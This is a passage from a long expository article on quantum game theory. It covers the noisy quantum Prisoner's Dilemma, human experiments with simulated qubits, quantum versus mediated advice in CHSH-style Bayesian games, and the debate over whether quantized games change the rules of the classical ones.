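The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma is less fragile. Özdemir, Shimamura and Imoto, in *Quantum advantage does not survive in the presence of a corrupt source*, let each of the two qubits arrive in the wrong state with probability $r$, independently of the other. At maximal entanglement, each player's payoff is then $3-r-r^2$ if both play Q and $1+3r-r^2$ if both defect:

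| Corruption rate $r$ | Both play Q | Both defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 2.69 | 1.69 |
| 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3/4 | 1.69 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

Defection improves because flipping a qubit that arrives flipped turns it back to C. The quantum players fall behind only if the source is wrong more than half the time and they don't know it. Özdemir and colleagues found that players who know the error rate can get 2.69 at $r=\tfrac34$ and 3 at $r=1$ by each making half the phase change of Q. Knowing the rate doesn't help at $r=\tfrac12$, where the shared state is completely random and every pair of moves gives each player 2.25.

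Decoherence is a different problem. Here the qubits start correctly but lose their phase relationship to the environment during the game. A simple model shows the effect at maximal entanglement. Suppose that between the two gates, a disturbance reverses the relative phase of the shared state with probability $e$. This exchanges the records CC and DD, and also CD and DC. Two players who use Q then average

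$$3(1-e)+1\cdot e=3-2e ,$$

while a player who defects against Q gets $5e$, because the disturbance turns a payoff of 0 into 5. Within the two-parameter set, (Q,Q) therefore remains an equilibrium as long as $e\le\tfrac37$. At $e=\tfrac12$, no phase information is left, and (Q,Q) pays 2, the same as mutual defection.

So moderate noise lowers the payoff without removing the equilibrium, which agrees with the general pattern Khan and colleagues report. They advise caution about that pattern because experimenters have chosen games in which the quantum equilibrium has a higher payoff than the classical one, so noise can do little except reduce the payoff.

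### People with simulated qubits

The hardware runs did not show whether people could find good quantum moves for themselves. A group at HP Labs tested this with paid volunteers. *Behavior of Multi-Agent Protocols Using Quantum Entanglement* (Chen, Hogg and Huberman, 2006) summarizes six experiments, each with 6 to 16 participants, who played in groups of two to four while a server simulated the qubits.

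Each player started a round with some money and could end up either keeping it or contributing it to the group. In most of the experiments, every unit contributed returned 0.75 units to each member, so contributing always cost the contributor a net 0.25 units but benefited everyone else. With two players, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the quantum version, each pair of players shared two entangled qubits. Each player chose a move from the full set by setting three angles, and the computer applied that move to all of the player's qubits. After the inverse gate and the measurement, the player contributed if any of their qubits came out as 1. The program also had two "what-if" tools, one that showed the probabilities for a guessed pair of moves and one that found the move that would produce a desired outcome against a guess at the opponent's move.

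Before choosing, players could twice broadcast three numbers to their group. After choosing, they learned the outcome but not the others' moves. The computer formed new groups every round, which made it harder to build a reputation.

Because players had the full set of moves, theory doesn't predict full cooperation. It predicts mixed equilibria in which a member of a group of $n$ contributes with probability $1-2^{-(n-1)}$:

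| Group size | Predicted contribution rate, quantum | Predicted contribution rate, classical |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 0% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues found that the quantum rates were consistent with these predictions and higher than the classical rates in every experiment. People also contributed in the classical game, contrary to the theory, perhaps out of altruism or concern for their reputation.

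*How Well Do People Play a Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma?*, by Chen and Hogg, concludes that people can learn to play the quantum game well without training in physics. Players nearly achieved the predicted payoffs but did not use the mixed strategies that the theory prescribes, so they may have reached those payoffs without finding an equilibrium. The contribution rates are weak evidence that people played well, because a group of players who picked all three angles at random would produce the same rates. Each measured qubit would then be 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the other players did.

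The same laboratory had less success with a quantum auction, in which bidders encoded their bids in qubits. Ordinary auctions achieved over 96% of the possible value by selling to the bidders who valued the items most. The quantum auctions achieved about 33%, largely because many ended without a winner.

The experimenters assigned both versions of the contribution game, so the volunteers did not choose the quantum rules. In all but the first experiment, the same people played both versions. The experiments did not test whether self-interested players would agree to hand their decisions to such a referee. When the volunteers returned their qubits, they also accepted in advance that the measurement would decide whether they paid.

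*Experimental Validation of Quantum Game Theory* (2007) claims that a quantum model can describe how people behave in ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. It uses four indicators calculated from the payoffs to predict how much people will cooperate, and compares the predictions with data from two experimental settings. A good fit would make the model useful for predicting cooperation, but the participants had only the two classical moves, so it wouldn't be evidence that anyone had played a quantum game.

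## What can shared entanglement do if the rules stay the same?

In the EWL protocol, the players hand their qubits back, and a joint measurement determines which moves count. With quantum advice, each player instead keeps their qubit, measures it, and then makes an ordinary move. There is no entangling gate to undo, and players are free to ignore the measurement result.

Karguine (2004), in *Coordination Games With Quantum Information*, separates games in which players share entanglement but the rules stay the same from games in which the moves are quantum operations. Landsburg makes the same distinction in terms of quantum randomization and quantum communication. Van Enk and Pike, in *Classical Rules in Quantum Games*, ask how far a quantum solution solves the classical game it came from. Players who use entanglement only as advice are at least still playing the classical game.

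### Advice from a mediator

Classical advice can be useful too. Suppose a trusted mediator draws a pair of moves at random, with probabilities that both players know, and tells each player only their own move. If neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys, the advice is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

In Chicken, with the same payoffs as before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. The mediator draws (C,C), (C,D) or (D,C), each with probability 1/3.

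If the mediator tells Alice to defect, she knows that Bob's advice was to cooperate. Defecting pays her 4 and cooperating would pay 3, so she obeys. If the mediator tells her to cooperate, Bob's advice is equally likely to be C or D. Cooperating then pays her $(3+1)/2=2$ on average, and defecting pays $(4+0)/2=2$, so she has nothing to gain by disobeying. The same is true for Bob, and each player averages

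$$\frac{3+1+4}{3}=\frac83\approx2.67 .$$

This is more than the 2 each player gets by randomizing independently, or the 2.5 each would get by tossing a public coin to decide who defects. No correlated equilibrium of this game gives the players a higher total. Alice obeys the advice to cooperate only if (C,D) is at least as likely as (C,C), and Bob only if (D,C) is. The probability of (C,C) therefore can't exceed 1/3. The players' payoffs add up to 6 at (C,C) and to 5 when only one defects, so the total is at most $5+\tfrac13$.

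The advice has to be private. If Alice could also see Bob's advice, she would defect whenever the mediator told them both to cooperate. Deckelbaum (2011) makes this point in *Quantum Correlated Equilibria in Classical Complete Information Games* about a similar game, in which the mediator draws one of three envelopes. A random signal that both players can see could not replace the mediator.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with advice

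Advice makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether it comes from a mediator or from an entangled particle. Defection is dominant, so it remains the best reply for both Alice and Bob, whatever the advice leads them to expect from each other. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium, so entanglement alone does not produce cooperation.

This argument assumes that Alice's own choice doesn't affect how likely Bob is to cooperate. For entangled particles, the no-signaling theorem guarantees this: nothing Alice does to her particle can change the probabilities of Bob's results. Karguine gives a short proof. Quantum theory represents a measurement by a set of operators, one for each possible result. Call Alice's operators $M_a$ and Bob's $N_b$. Alice's add up to the identity $I$, because some result must occur. If $\rho$ describes the shared state, then the probability that Bob gets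 result $b$ is

$$P(b)=\sum_a \operatorname{tr}\bigl(\rho\,M_a\otimes N_b\bigr)=\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\rho\,I\otimes N_b\bigr),$$

where the trace, tr, turns the state and the operators into a probability. Alice's measurement has dropped out of the formula. Her result can help her predict Bob's, but she can't influence it.

The theorem doesn't cover the recorded moves in the EWL protocol, because the referee measures both qubits jointly. If Bob plays D, Alice can make the referee record it as C by playing Q, so defection is no longer dominant.

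### Can entangled particles replace the mediator?

The games so far have had full information: both players know the payoffs, and neither has private knowledge that affects them. Dahl and Landsburg (2011), whose paper has the same title as Meyer's, *Quantum Strategies*, credit Levine with observing that quantum advice leads only to correlated equilibria in such games. They confirm this and show that not every correlated equilibrium can arise this way.

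A mediator can reproduce any equilibrium with quantum advice. In such an equilibrium, each player makes a particular measurement and translates the result into a move, so the two measurements together give each pair of moves some probability. The mediator can draw pairs with the same probabilities and recommend to each player only their own move. If Alice could gain by disobeying the mediator, she could also gain in the quantum version by making the same measurement and then playing the other move. She can't gain there because it is an equilibrium, so she can't gain by disobeying the mediator either.

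The converse fails because entangled particles give players an extra way to deviate. A player who hears from a mediator can only obey or disobey, but a player with a particle can also measure it differently. Dahl and Landsburg's example is the Battle of the Sexes with one player's moves renamed. Under the original names, a mediator could give the players matching advice three times out of four, with each player equally likely to be told opera or television. This is a correlated equilibrium with an expected payoff of 1.125 for each player.

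Now let the players share the state $(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt2$ and measure it at angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Their results agree with probability

$$\cos^2(\alpha-\beta),$$

so angles 30° apart reproduce the mediator's advice. But either player could turn their own measurement by 30°, match the other every time and raise the average payoff to 1.5. The only equilibria that use the particles in this way are those in which the players always match.

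In that example the deviation helps both players. In Chicken, the same freedom destroys the best correlated equilibrium. The obvious way to replace the mediator is to share the state

$$\frac{|CC\rangle+|CD\rangle+|DC\rangle}{\sqrt3}$$

and let each player measure their qubit and play the result. If Alice first applies a Hadamard to her qubit, the state becomes

$$\frac{2|CC\rangle+|CD\rangle+|DD\rangle}{\sqrt6}.$$

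She then measures and plays the opposite of her result, while Bob plays his result as agreed. The moves are (D,C) with probability 2/3, and (D,D) and (C,D) with probability 1/6 each. Her average payoff rises from 2.67 to $\tfrac{17}{6}$, or about 2.83.

Deckelbaum uses this deviation in a game with payoffs of 6 and 0, and proves that no shared pure state, however many qubits it contains, can sustain the three-way draw as an equilibrium. In both that game and Chicken, choosing one move instead of the other gains a player a fixed amount against one of the opponent's moves and loses the same amount against the other. The proof therefore also rules out the equilibrium that gives each player 8/3 in Chicken.

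The restriction to pure states rules out having somebody prepare $|CC\rangle$, $|CD\rangle$ or $|DC\rangle$ at random and hand out the qubits. The equilibrium would survive this, since there is no interference to exploit, but the players would have to trust whoever made the draw not to reveal it to one of them, and Deckelbaum wanted to do without a trusted mediator. A pure state such as $(|CD\rangle+|DC\rangle)/\sqrt2$ does work in Chicken, because each player's move is always the best reply to the other's. Each player's average payoff is 2.5, the same as with a public coin toss.

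Levine's observation holds when players move simultaneously, but Deckelbaum also found that in games with several stages, entanglement can produce equilibria that no mediator of the usual kind can. The example has four players and no private information from outside the game.

Equilibria of the EWL game need not be correlated equilibria of the classical game at all. Landsburg writes that they seem to have no natural interpretation in those terms. One can check individual cases by asking whether the players would obey a mediator who recommended the recorded outcomes with the same probabilities:

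| EWL equilibrium at maximal entanglement | Recorded outcomes | Correlated equilibrium of the classical game? |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, (Q,Q) | CC | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, two-move mixtures | CD or DC, equally often | No |
| Chicken, (Q,Q) | CC | No |
| Chicken, two-move mixtures | CD or DC, equally often | Yes |
| Battle of the Sexes, two-move mixtures | OO or TT, equally often | Yes |

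In the cases marked "No", a player whom the mediator told to cooperate would sometimes or always do better by defecting. In the other two cases, the players could get the same result from a coin toss that both can see.

### A game with two questions

Entanglement becomes more useful in Bayesian games, where players have private information. The standard example is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. In Dahl and Landsburg's description, a referee asks each player either "Do you like cats?" or "Do you like dogs?", choosing each player's question with a separate fair coin toss. The players can't communicate, and neither knows the other's question. They win if their answers agree, unless both were asked about cats, in which case they win if their answers differ.

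Without entanglement, Alice and Bob can win 75% of the time by always saying yes. To see why they can't do better, suppose each player has settled on an answer to each question. To win in every case, Alice's answer about cats would have to match Bob's about dogs, which would have to match Alice's about dogs, which would have to match Bob's about cats. Alice's and Bob's answers about cats would then match, but the rules require them to differ. So they must lose on at least one of the four combinations of questions. Tossing coins or taking advice from a mediator who doesn't know the questions doesn't help, because either method only chooses at random among such sets of answers.

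With a pair of entangled photons in the state $(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt2$, the players can win about 85% of the time. Each sets a polarizing filter to an angle that depends on the question and answers according to the result:

- Alice uses −22.5° for cats and 22.5° for dogs.
- Bob uses 0° for dogs and 45° for cats.

The formula $\cos^2(\alpha-\beta)$ then gives their chance of agreeing:

| Alice's question | Bob's question | Angle between filters | Chance of agreeing | Chance of winning |
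|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | Dogs | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Dogs | Dogs | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Dogs | Cats | 22.5° | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Cats | Cats | 67.5° | 14.6% | 85.4% |

The four angles are spaced 22.5° apart. Measurements at neighboring angles usually give the same result, while measurements at the two outermost angles, which are the two settings for cats, usually give different results.

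### The Bell inequality behind the limit

The classical limit follows from a Bell inequality. Write $A_c$ and $A_d$ for Alice's answers about cats and dogs, and $B_c$ and $B_d$ for Bob's. If all four answers exist, then

$$P(A_c\ne B_c)\;\le\;P(A_c\ne B_d)+P(B_d\ne A_d)+P(A_d\ne B_c),$$

because the ends of a chain can differ only if two neighbors differ somewhere along it. For the photons, the left side is 0.854 and the right side is only $3\times0.146=0.439$. The photons can break the inequality because each player can make only one of their two measurements. There is no set of four results for the argument to apply to.

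Physicists often write the inequality in another form. For each pair of questions, let $E$ be the probability that the answers agree minus the probability that they differ. Then

$$-2\;\le\;S=-E_{cc}+E_{cd}+E_{dc}+E_{dd}\;\le\;2$$

for any players without entanglement, and the chance of winning is $\tfrac12+\tfrac{S}{8}$. The classical maximum, $S=2$, gives 75%. Boris Tsirelson proved in 1980 that quantum mechanics allows at most $S=2\sqrt2$, which gives $\cos^2(\pi/8)$, or about 85.4%. The strategy above is therefore the best possible. It is also an equilibrium, since the players win or lose together and neither could raise their shared chance of winning.

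Players limited only by no-signaling could win even more often than with shared entanglement. *Quantum Advantage in Bayesian Games* (Milchtaich, 2025) describes a mediator who knows both questions. The mediator tosses a fair coin to choose Alice's answer, then gives Bob the same answer or the opposite one, whichever wins. Each player sees only a fair coin toss and learns nothing about the other's question, yet they win every time. Quantum advice is strictly more powerful than advice from a mediator who doesn't know the questions, but strictly less powerful than advice from this one.

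Brunner and Linden showed in *Bell nonlocality and Bayesian game theory* (2012) that, in general, quantum advice gives players an advantage whenever a player's average payoff corresponds to a Bell inequality that entangled particles can violate. La Mura had already found in *Correlated Equilibria of Classical Strategic Games with Quantum Signals* that quantum signals can make players better off than any correlated equilibrium with classical signals.

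Brandenburger (2006), in *How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?*, uses a version of the argument, due to the physicist Lucien Hardy, that needs no numerical limit. Suppose the players' answers follow three rules:

- If both hear the question about dogs, they never both say yes.
- If Alice hears "cats" and Bob hears "dogs", Alice never says yes while Bob says no.
- If Bob hears "cats" and Alice hears "dogs", Bob never says yes while Alice says no.

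Players who follow all three rules using classical signals that are independent of the questions can never both say yes to cats. If they did, the last two rules would commit each of them to saying yes to dogs, which the first rule forbids. Players who share entanglement can follow all three rules and still sometimes both say yes to cats.

Players who share entanglement can win some larger games every time. In the Mermin–Peres magic square game, which Milchtaich reviews, Alice fills in one row of a three-by-three grid and Bob one column. Their entries must follow rules about their product and match in the square where the row and column cross. Classical players can succeed for at most eight of the nine combinations of row and column, while players who share two entangled pairs succeed for all nine.

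### When the players must decide

Classically, it makes no difference whether a player prepares answers to both questions in advance or waits for the question and then randomizes. Harold Kuhn proved a general version of this equivalence, and Dahl and Landsburg show that it fails with entanglement. Players who wait for their questions before measuring can win 85% of the time. If they had to commit to both answers beforehand, even by measuring entangled particles, the argument about four fixed answers would apply and they would win at most 75% of the time.

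Entanglement also brings no benefit in a coordination game if the payoff depends on only one player's private information, as Karguine proves. Suppose it depends only on the question Alice receives. Bob can then make the same measurement every time, so someone could draw his result in advance, with the same probabilities as the measurement, and tell it to both players. Alice could then use her question and a random draw to choose an answer with the right correlation to his. This gives the same average payoff without entanglement.

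### Is this hidden communication?

Landsburg's use of the cats-and-dogs game led to an argument on the blog Crooked Timber. Daniel (2004), in *Raining cats and dogs …*, objected that sharing entangled particles amounts to cheating in a game without communication. In his version, the other player answers at random, and a butler notes the question and the answer. The butler then goes to Daniel, sees his question and tells him what to say. Daniel can't work out the other player's question or answer from this. Still, he argued that nobody would call this a game without communication, and that quantum game theory only moves some games from one familiar category to another.

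Landsburg replied in the comments that no real butler would carry messages under such odd restrictions, whereas entangled particles do behave this way. The classical model without communication poorly describes players who share these particles but have no other link, so a model for them is worth having.

The two disagree less about the results than about what to call them. But the comparison with the butler misses a physical difference. The butler has to carry information about one player's question to the other, while the photons can be far apart and nothing passes between them after the referee asks the questions. The butler is also more powerful. Daniel calculated that the arrangement would win seven times out of eight, but the first commenter pointed out that the butler can always name a winning answer, whereas entangled players can win at most 85.4% of the time.

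### Players who want different things

In the CHSH game, both players want the same result. Pappa, Kumar and colleagues (2014), in *Nonlocality and conflicting interest games*, asked whether quantum advice also helps when their interests conflict, and combined the CHSH game with the Battle of the Sexes. Each player privately receives a random bit, 0 or 1, and then chooses a move, also 0 or 1. The payoffs depend on the two bits:

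| Moves (Alice, Bob) | At least one bit is 0 | Both bits are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, ½) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (½, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (¾, ¾) |

The players need to match unless both bits are 1, in which case they need to differ. When they match, Alice prefers 0 and Bob prefers 1.

Without advice, the game has three equilibria. One pays 9/16 (0.5625) to each player. The other two pay 11/16 (0.6875) to one player and 7/16 (0.4375) to the other. With the CHSH measurements, each player gets

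$$\tfrac34\cos^2\tfrac{\pi}{8}\approx0.64 ,$$

and Pappa and colleagues verified numerically that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

In the table, the players' payoffs add up to 1.5 whenever they coordinate correctly, and otherwise both get nothing. Their total expected payoff is therefore 1.5 times their probability of winning the CHSH game. This gives the same limits as before, 1.125 with classical advice and 1.28 with quantum advice. Measurements of the entangled photons match on 0 and on 1 equally often, so neither player is favored.

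With quantum advice, both players get more than they would in any classical equilibrium with equal payoffs. But Alice would still prefer the classical equilibrium that gives her 0.6875. The players therefore still disagree about which equilibrium to play, although the fair option is now more attractive.

The team also tested the strategy with a commercial source of entangled photons. The measured payoffs were 0.621 for Alice and 0.625 for Bob, a total of 1.246. This total is above the classical limit of 1.125 but falls slightly below the quantum prediction because the source did not produce a perfectly entangled state. As in the EWL experiments, the apparatus carried out strategies chosen by the experimenters. But the payoffs here exceed what any classical advice could achieve in the same game, so the comparison doesn't depend on a change in the rules.

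*Strong Quantum Solutions in Conflicting Interest Bayesian Games* (2017) introduces a class of asymmetric games with conflicting interests and finds a qualitatively stronger quantum advantage in them.

### Advice that hides information

Milchtaich argues that examples like the CHSH game show only part of what quantum advice can do. In these games, entanglement lets players coordinate in ways that are otherwise impossible, but the payoffs reward exactly this coordination, so nobody is tempted to deviate. In general, advice must also give players a reason to follow it, which can require keeping information from them.

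In one of Milchtaich's games, each player is privately of type I or type II with equal probability, and chooses + or −. Both players always get the same payoff. If their types are the same, they get 4 each for choosing different moves. If their types differ, they get 15 each for both choosing +. Everything else pays 0. The example concerns advice with the following pattern, in which each player hears + half the time:

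| Types | Chance that the recommended moves match |
|---|---|
| Same | 26.5% |
| Different | 94.1% |

This pattern satisfies the Bell inequalities, so a classical mediator who doesn't know the types can produce it. The mediator has to give each player two instructions, one for each type, and let the player follow the one that matches their type. But a player can learn enough from the unused instruction to gain by disobeying. In Milchtaich's version of the scheme, a player whose instructions are − for both types can infer that the other player has either − for both types or + for both. In either case, the player would do better by choosing +. Milchtaich used linear programming to check every other way for such a mediator to produce the pattern, and found that they all fail for the same reason.

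An entangled pair solves the problem. Each type measures the spin of the player's particle in a different direction, and the result is the recommended move. The two measurements are incompatible, so making one destroys the chance to learn the other's result. A player therefore never sees the move recommended to the other type, and following the recommendation becomes an equilibrium.

Sealed envelopes would also work in this game if the mediator prepared one for each type and somebody made sure that each player opened only one. With entangled particles, nobody has to enforce that limit. A player who opened the wrong envelope could get at most 4.75 on average, compared with 5 for opening the right one and following the advice.

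In another of Milchtaich's games, even sealed envelopes fail. The players get 1 each if their moves match and −1 each if they don't. Both players are of type II with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed pairs has probability 0.3, so two players of type I never meet. The advice matches 93% of the time for players of different types but only 25% of the time for two players of type II. A type II player is therefore tempted to open the type I envelope, whose contents usually match the other player's type II advice. To deter this, the two type I envelopes would have to disagree at least 97.8% of the time, so that a player who cheats against a type I opponent is almost sure to lose. Under the Bell inequalities they can disagree at most 88.4% of the time, but with an entangled pair they can disagree every time.

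Milchtaich traces these advantages to two features of quantum measurement. If each player has only one possible measurement, quantum advice leads to the same equilibria as a classical mediator who doesn't know the types. If each player can choose among several measurements that are all compatible, it leads to the same equilibria as sealed envelopes. Any equilibria beyond those require incompatible measurements.

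In both example games, the players would earn more by ignoring the advice and always choosing +, which is also an equilibrium. They would average 7.5 instead of 5 in the first game and 1 instead of 0.32 in the second. So the examples show that quantum advice can sustain patterns of play that classical advice can't, but not that players would want these patterns. Milchtaich shows that the same classification applies to payoffs, so in some other games the difference between quantum and classical advice affects what players can earn.

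## Is the quantum game an extension of the classical game or a different game?

Quantum advice does not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both players still defect whatever they learn from their particles. The EWL protocol gives a different result, and van Enk and Pike argued in 2002 that it does so by replacing the original game with a different one.

Van Enk and Pike compare the quantum Prisoner's Dilemma with Shor's algorithm, which factors large numbers on a quantum computer. Factoring is the same problem whichever machine does the work, so a quantum method can solve it. The permitted moves, however, are part of a game's definition, so players who escape mutual defection by using the quantum move Q have found an equilibrium of a game that includes Q. Van Enk and Pike allow that the situation behind a game may leave room for new rules, but they doubt that this is true of the Prisoner's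 Dilemma. Its players are suspects under interrogation, and someone on the interrogators' side would have to supply them with an entangled state.

### A switch and a button

Van Enk and Pike point out that nothing in the three-by-three table for C, D and Q is quantum mechanical. They describe Q in ordinary words, as a move that reverses the other player's classical choice. If Q also counts as defection by the player who uses it, this becomes a complete rule, and the same idea covers X. Imagine that each player has a switch, set to C or D, and a button that reverses the setting of the other player's switch:

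| EWL move | Switch | Button |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | Not pressed |
| D | D | Not pressed |
| Q | D | Pressed |
| X | C | Pressed |

If both players choose Q, each selects D and reverses the other's selection, so the referee records CC. If Alice defects against Q, Bob's button changes her D to C, and she gets 0. The machine has no quantum parts, but it reproduces all sixteen outcomes for the four named moves at maximal entanglement.

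Phoenix and Khan (2012), in *The Role of Correlation in Quantum and Classical Games*, give the physical reason why such a machine works. Alice touches only her own qubit, but the gates before and after her move spread its effect to both. For Q, the calculation is short:

$$J^\dagger(Q\otimes C)J=\cos\gamma\;Q\otimes C\;-\;i\sin\gamma\;X\otimes D .$$

The first term flips neither qubit, and the second flips both. At maximal entanglement only the second remains, so Alice's phase change reverses Bob's record as well as her own. Phoenix and Khan conclude that the independence of the players' moves in an entangled game is "something of an illusion".

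The machine has no setting for moves in between, such as the miracle move, because their payoffs involve interference. For these, van Enk and Pike use a cruder classical model, in which someone writes down the players' operations and the state of the qubits and calculates the result. This model is inefficient but gives the right payoffs.

Noncooperative game theory studies players who can't communicate or make binding agreements. Van Enk and Pike also object that such players can't use correlated random variables, which an entangled pair supplies. This objection is weaker than the one about rules. Aumann's correlated equilibrium already gives noncooperative players correlated signals, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma such signals change nothing. The machine contains no random variables, yet (Q,Q) is still an equilibrium if the players have only C, D and Q. Cooperation becomes stable because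 each player can alter what the referee records for the other.

### What a proper extension must satisfy

The best reply to van Enk and Pike is that game theorists routinely enlarge games. Bleiler (2008), in *A Formalism for Quantum Games and an Application*, defines a game as a function that takes one strategy from each player and returns the outcomes. When Nash let players randomize, he gave this function a larger domain. A "mixed-strategy equilibrium" of a game with no pure equilibrium is, strictly speaking, an equilibrium of the larger game. Bleiler blames the usual wording for much of the confusion about quantum games.

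Correlated equilibrium extends a game in the same way. In a two-by-two game with a mediator, each player has four strategies: follow the mediator's recommendation, do the opposite, always play the first move, or always play the second. The last two ignore the mediator, so the larger game still contains the original one.

Bleiler requires the same of a quantum game. A quantization is *proper* if each classical move has a counterpart among the quantum moves and the players get the classical payoffs when they use only those counterparts. It is *complete* if it also contains the game with mixed strategies. The EWL protocol is complete at every level of entanglement, because the phase-free moves reproduce all classical mixtures. *Nash equilibrium in quantum superpositions* (2011) stresses that quantizations, unlike mixed extensions, don't automatically meet this requirement. Marinatto and Weber's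 scheme doesn't meet it when the qubits start maximally entangled.

According to *Quantum Multiplexers, Parrondo Games, and Proper Quantization* (2009), a proper quantization makes it meaningful to compare new equilibria with those of the original game. Bleiler's example is uniform random play in the maximally entangled Prisoner's Dilemma, which gives each player 2.25. No correlated equilibrium of the classical game gives either player more than 1, so Bleiler concludes that quantization offers game theory something new.

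The definition is sound, but it doesn't separate quantum extensions from classical ones. The switch-and-button machine is also a proper extension, because players who leave the buttons alone are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Uniform play on the machine is also an equilibrium and gives each player the same 2.25. A simpler extension adds one move, K, a signed offer to cooperate if the other player signs too and to defect otherwise. Two signers get 3 each, and a player who withdraws gets at most 1, so (K,K) is an equilibrium. This game still contains the original, but few people would say that a contract solves the Prisoner's Dilemma without changing the rules.

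Bleiler's other example is a zero-sum game called Simplified Poker. The first player wins 5/4 if both choose their first move, 5/2 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. In the classical equilibrium, the first player averages 5/6. Uniform play in the quantum version raises this to 15/16, which Bleiler calls "even more remarkable" than the result for the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the second player's average loss rises by the same amount, so that player would be better off insisting on the original rules. This is hard to explain if the two versions are the same game.

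### How far the comparison with mixed strategies goes

The three enlargements make quite different demands:

| | Mixed strategies | A mediator's advice | EWL protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the players need | A private coin | Private messages | Entangled qubits |
| What the referee must do | Read the two moves | Read the two moves | Entangle the qubits, reverse the gate and measure |
| Can one player start using it alone? | Yes | No | No |
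| Can the other player alter one's recorded move? | No | No | Yes |
| Do all the original pure equilibria survive? | Yes | Yes | Not always |

A player can randomize without anyone else's cooperation. Alice can toss a coin in private and submit C or D, and the referee can't tell that she tossed it. The EWL protocol requires the referee to redesign the procedure and Bob to return a qubit that is entangled with Alice's.

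The last row holds because a mixed strategy's payoff is an average of its pure moves' payoffs, so it can't exceed the best of them. Against an opponent who plays D, no classical move does better than D, so no mixture does either, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the mixed extension. Q does better than D against that opponent, so mutual defection is not an equilibrium once Q is allowed.

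The embedding condition preserves the classical game only while both players keep to classical moves. In the mixed extension, a player who submits D has defected, whatever the other player does. In the EWL game, Bob can play D and still receive a cooperator's payoff if the other player makes a quantum move. The comparison with mixed strategies shows that enlarging a game is normal, but not that players of the original game could use this particular enlargement.

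### The cost of a classical simulation

Eisert and colleagues anticipated the objection that a classical device could run their game. Alice and Bob could telephone their angles to a judge, who would calculate the four outcome probabilities and toss a four-sided coin weighted to match. But with the two-parameter strategy set, each player would have to send the judge two real numbers, whereas in the quantum version each returns one qubit. Eisert and colleagues concluded that only quantum mechanics allows this game in an environment with limited resources.

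The quantum game saves a small amount of communication. Naming one of the four moves C, D, Q and X takes two bits, one for the switch and one for the button, so the classical players send four bits in all. The quantum players return two qubits, which the referee must first entangle and deliver to them. The classical simulation needs exact real numbers only if it must be perfect for every possible move. If the players round each angle to one of 1,024 evenly spaced values, they send 40 bits between them, and no expected payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma changes by more than 0.02. Du and colleagues' experiment, with errors of up to 8%, could not have detected the difference.

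Van Enk and Pike reply that efficiency plays no role in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players care about their payoffs, which don't depend on how many messages the referee handles. *Investigations in quantum games using EPR-type set-ups* similarly summarizes their position as holding that efficiency is the only defense left for the quantum solution and is irrelevant in a one-shot game. Communication could matter in a game where it takes substantial resources, and van Enk and Pike call it a nontrivial question how much of it players need to reach a given solution. But that question is about the resources needed to run a game, and running the enlarged game with fewer resources doesn't make it the original game.

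### Does the game violate a Bell inequality?

Eisert and colleagues also argued that the game is quantum because its probabilities violate inequalities implied by any local hidden-variable model of their scheme. In such a model, each particle carries prepared answers.

For one feature of the records, this is correct. The inverse gate preserves whether the two recorded moves agree, so they agree exactly as often as they would if Alice and Bob each measured their own qubit far apart. Let both players fix the phase at $\phi=\pi/4$ and choose between two values of $\theta$. By the probability formulas for maximal entanglement, their records agree with probability $\cos^2\tfrac{\theta_A+\theta_B}{2}$:

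| | Bob: $\theta=67.5°$ | Bob: $\theta=157.5°$ |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: $\theta=67.5°$ | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Alice: $\theta=157.5°$ | 14.6% | 85.4% |

If each qubit carried predetermined measurement results, the bottom-right entry could be at most three times 14.6%, or 43.9%. The violation of this limit is as large as in the cats-and-dogs game.

A Bell inequality violation rules out answers prepared in advance only if neither player's result can depend on the other player's choice. In a Bell test, distance ensures this. In the EWL protocol, the referee has both qubits in one place before measuring, which is why van Enk and Pike say that nonlocal correlations play no role there. A referee who knows both players' angles can produce the percentages above with ordinary random numbers.

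The individual records show even more clearly that the game is not a Bell test. If Alice plays C and Bob switches from C to Q, her record changes from C to D with certainty. The no-signaling theorem rules this out for measurements at distant places. The Prisoner's Dilemma needs these individual records because its payoffs depend on who defected as well as on whether the moves agree. The payoffs of this game therefore provide no evidence that anything nonclassical happened, although the entangled state could violate a Bell inequality in another experiment.

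### Games played with physical objects

A different defense starts from the fact that every game anyone plays has a physical form. Eisert and Wilkens note that classical players also need something to carry their decisions, such as ballots, faxes or emails. If a game involves transferring information, one may ask what happens when the carriers are quantum systems.

*Playing Games with Quantum Mechanics* (Phoenix and Khan, 2012) develops this into a general account of "playable games". Every playable game has objects in some initial state, a set of things the players may do to them, a measurement, and a rule that turns the result into payoffs. Descriptions of classical games usually leave the initial state and the measurement out, since both are obvious.

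One of their examples is purely classical. Each player receives three coins showing heads, may turn over any of them, and may also turn over one of the other player's coins. Counting the option of turning over none, each player has eight choices for their own coins and four for the other player's, which gives 32 strategies. The 1,024 pairs of strategies lead to only 64 possible final states of the six coins. As in the EWL game, one can't infer a player's strategy from that player's coins.

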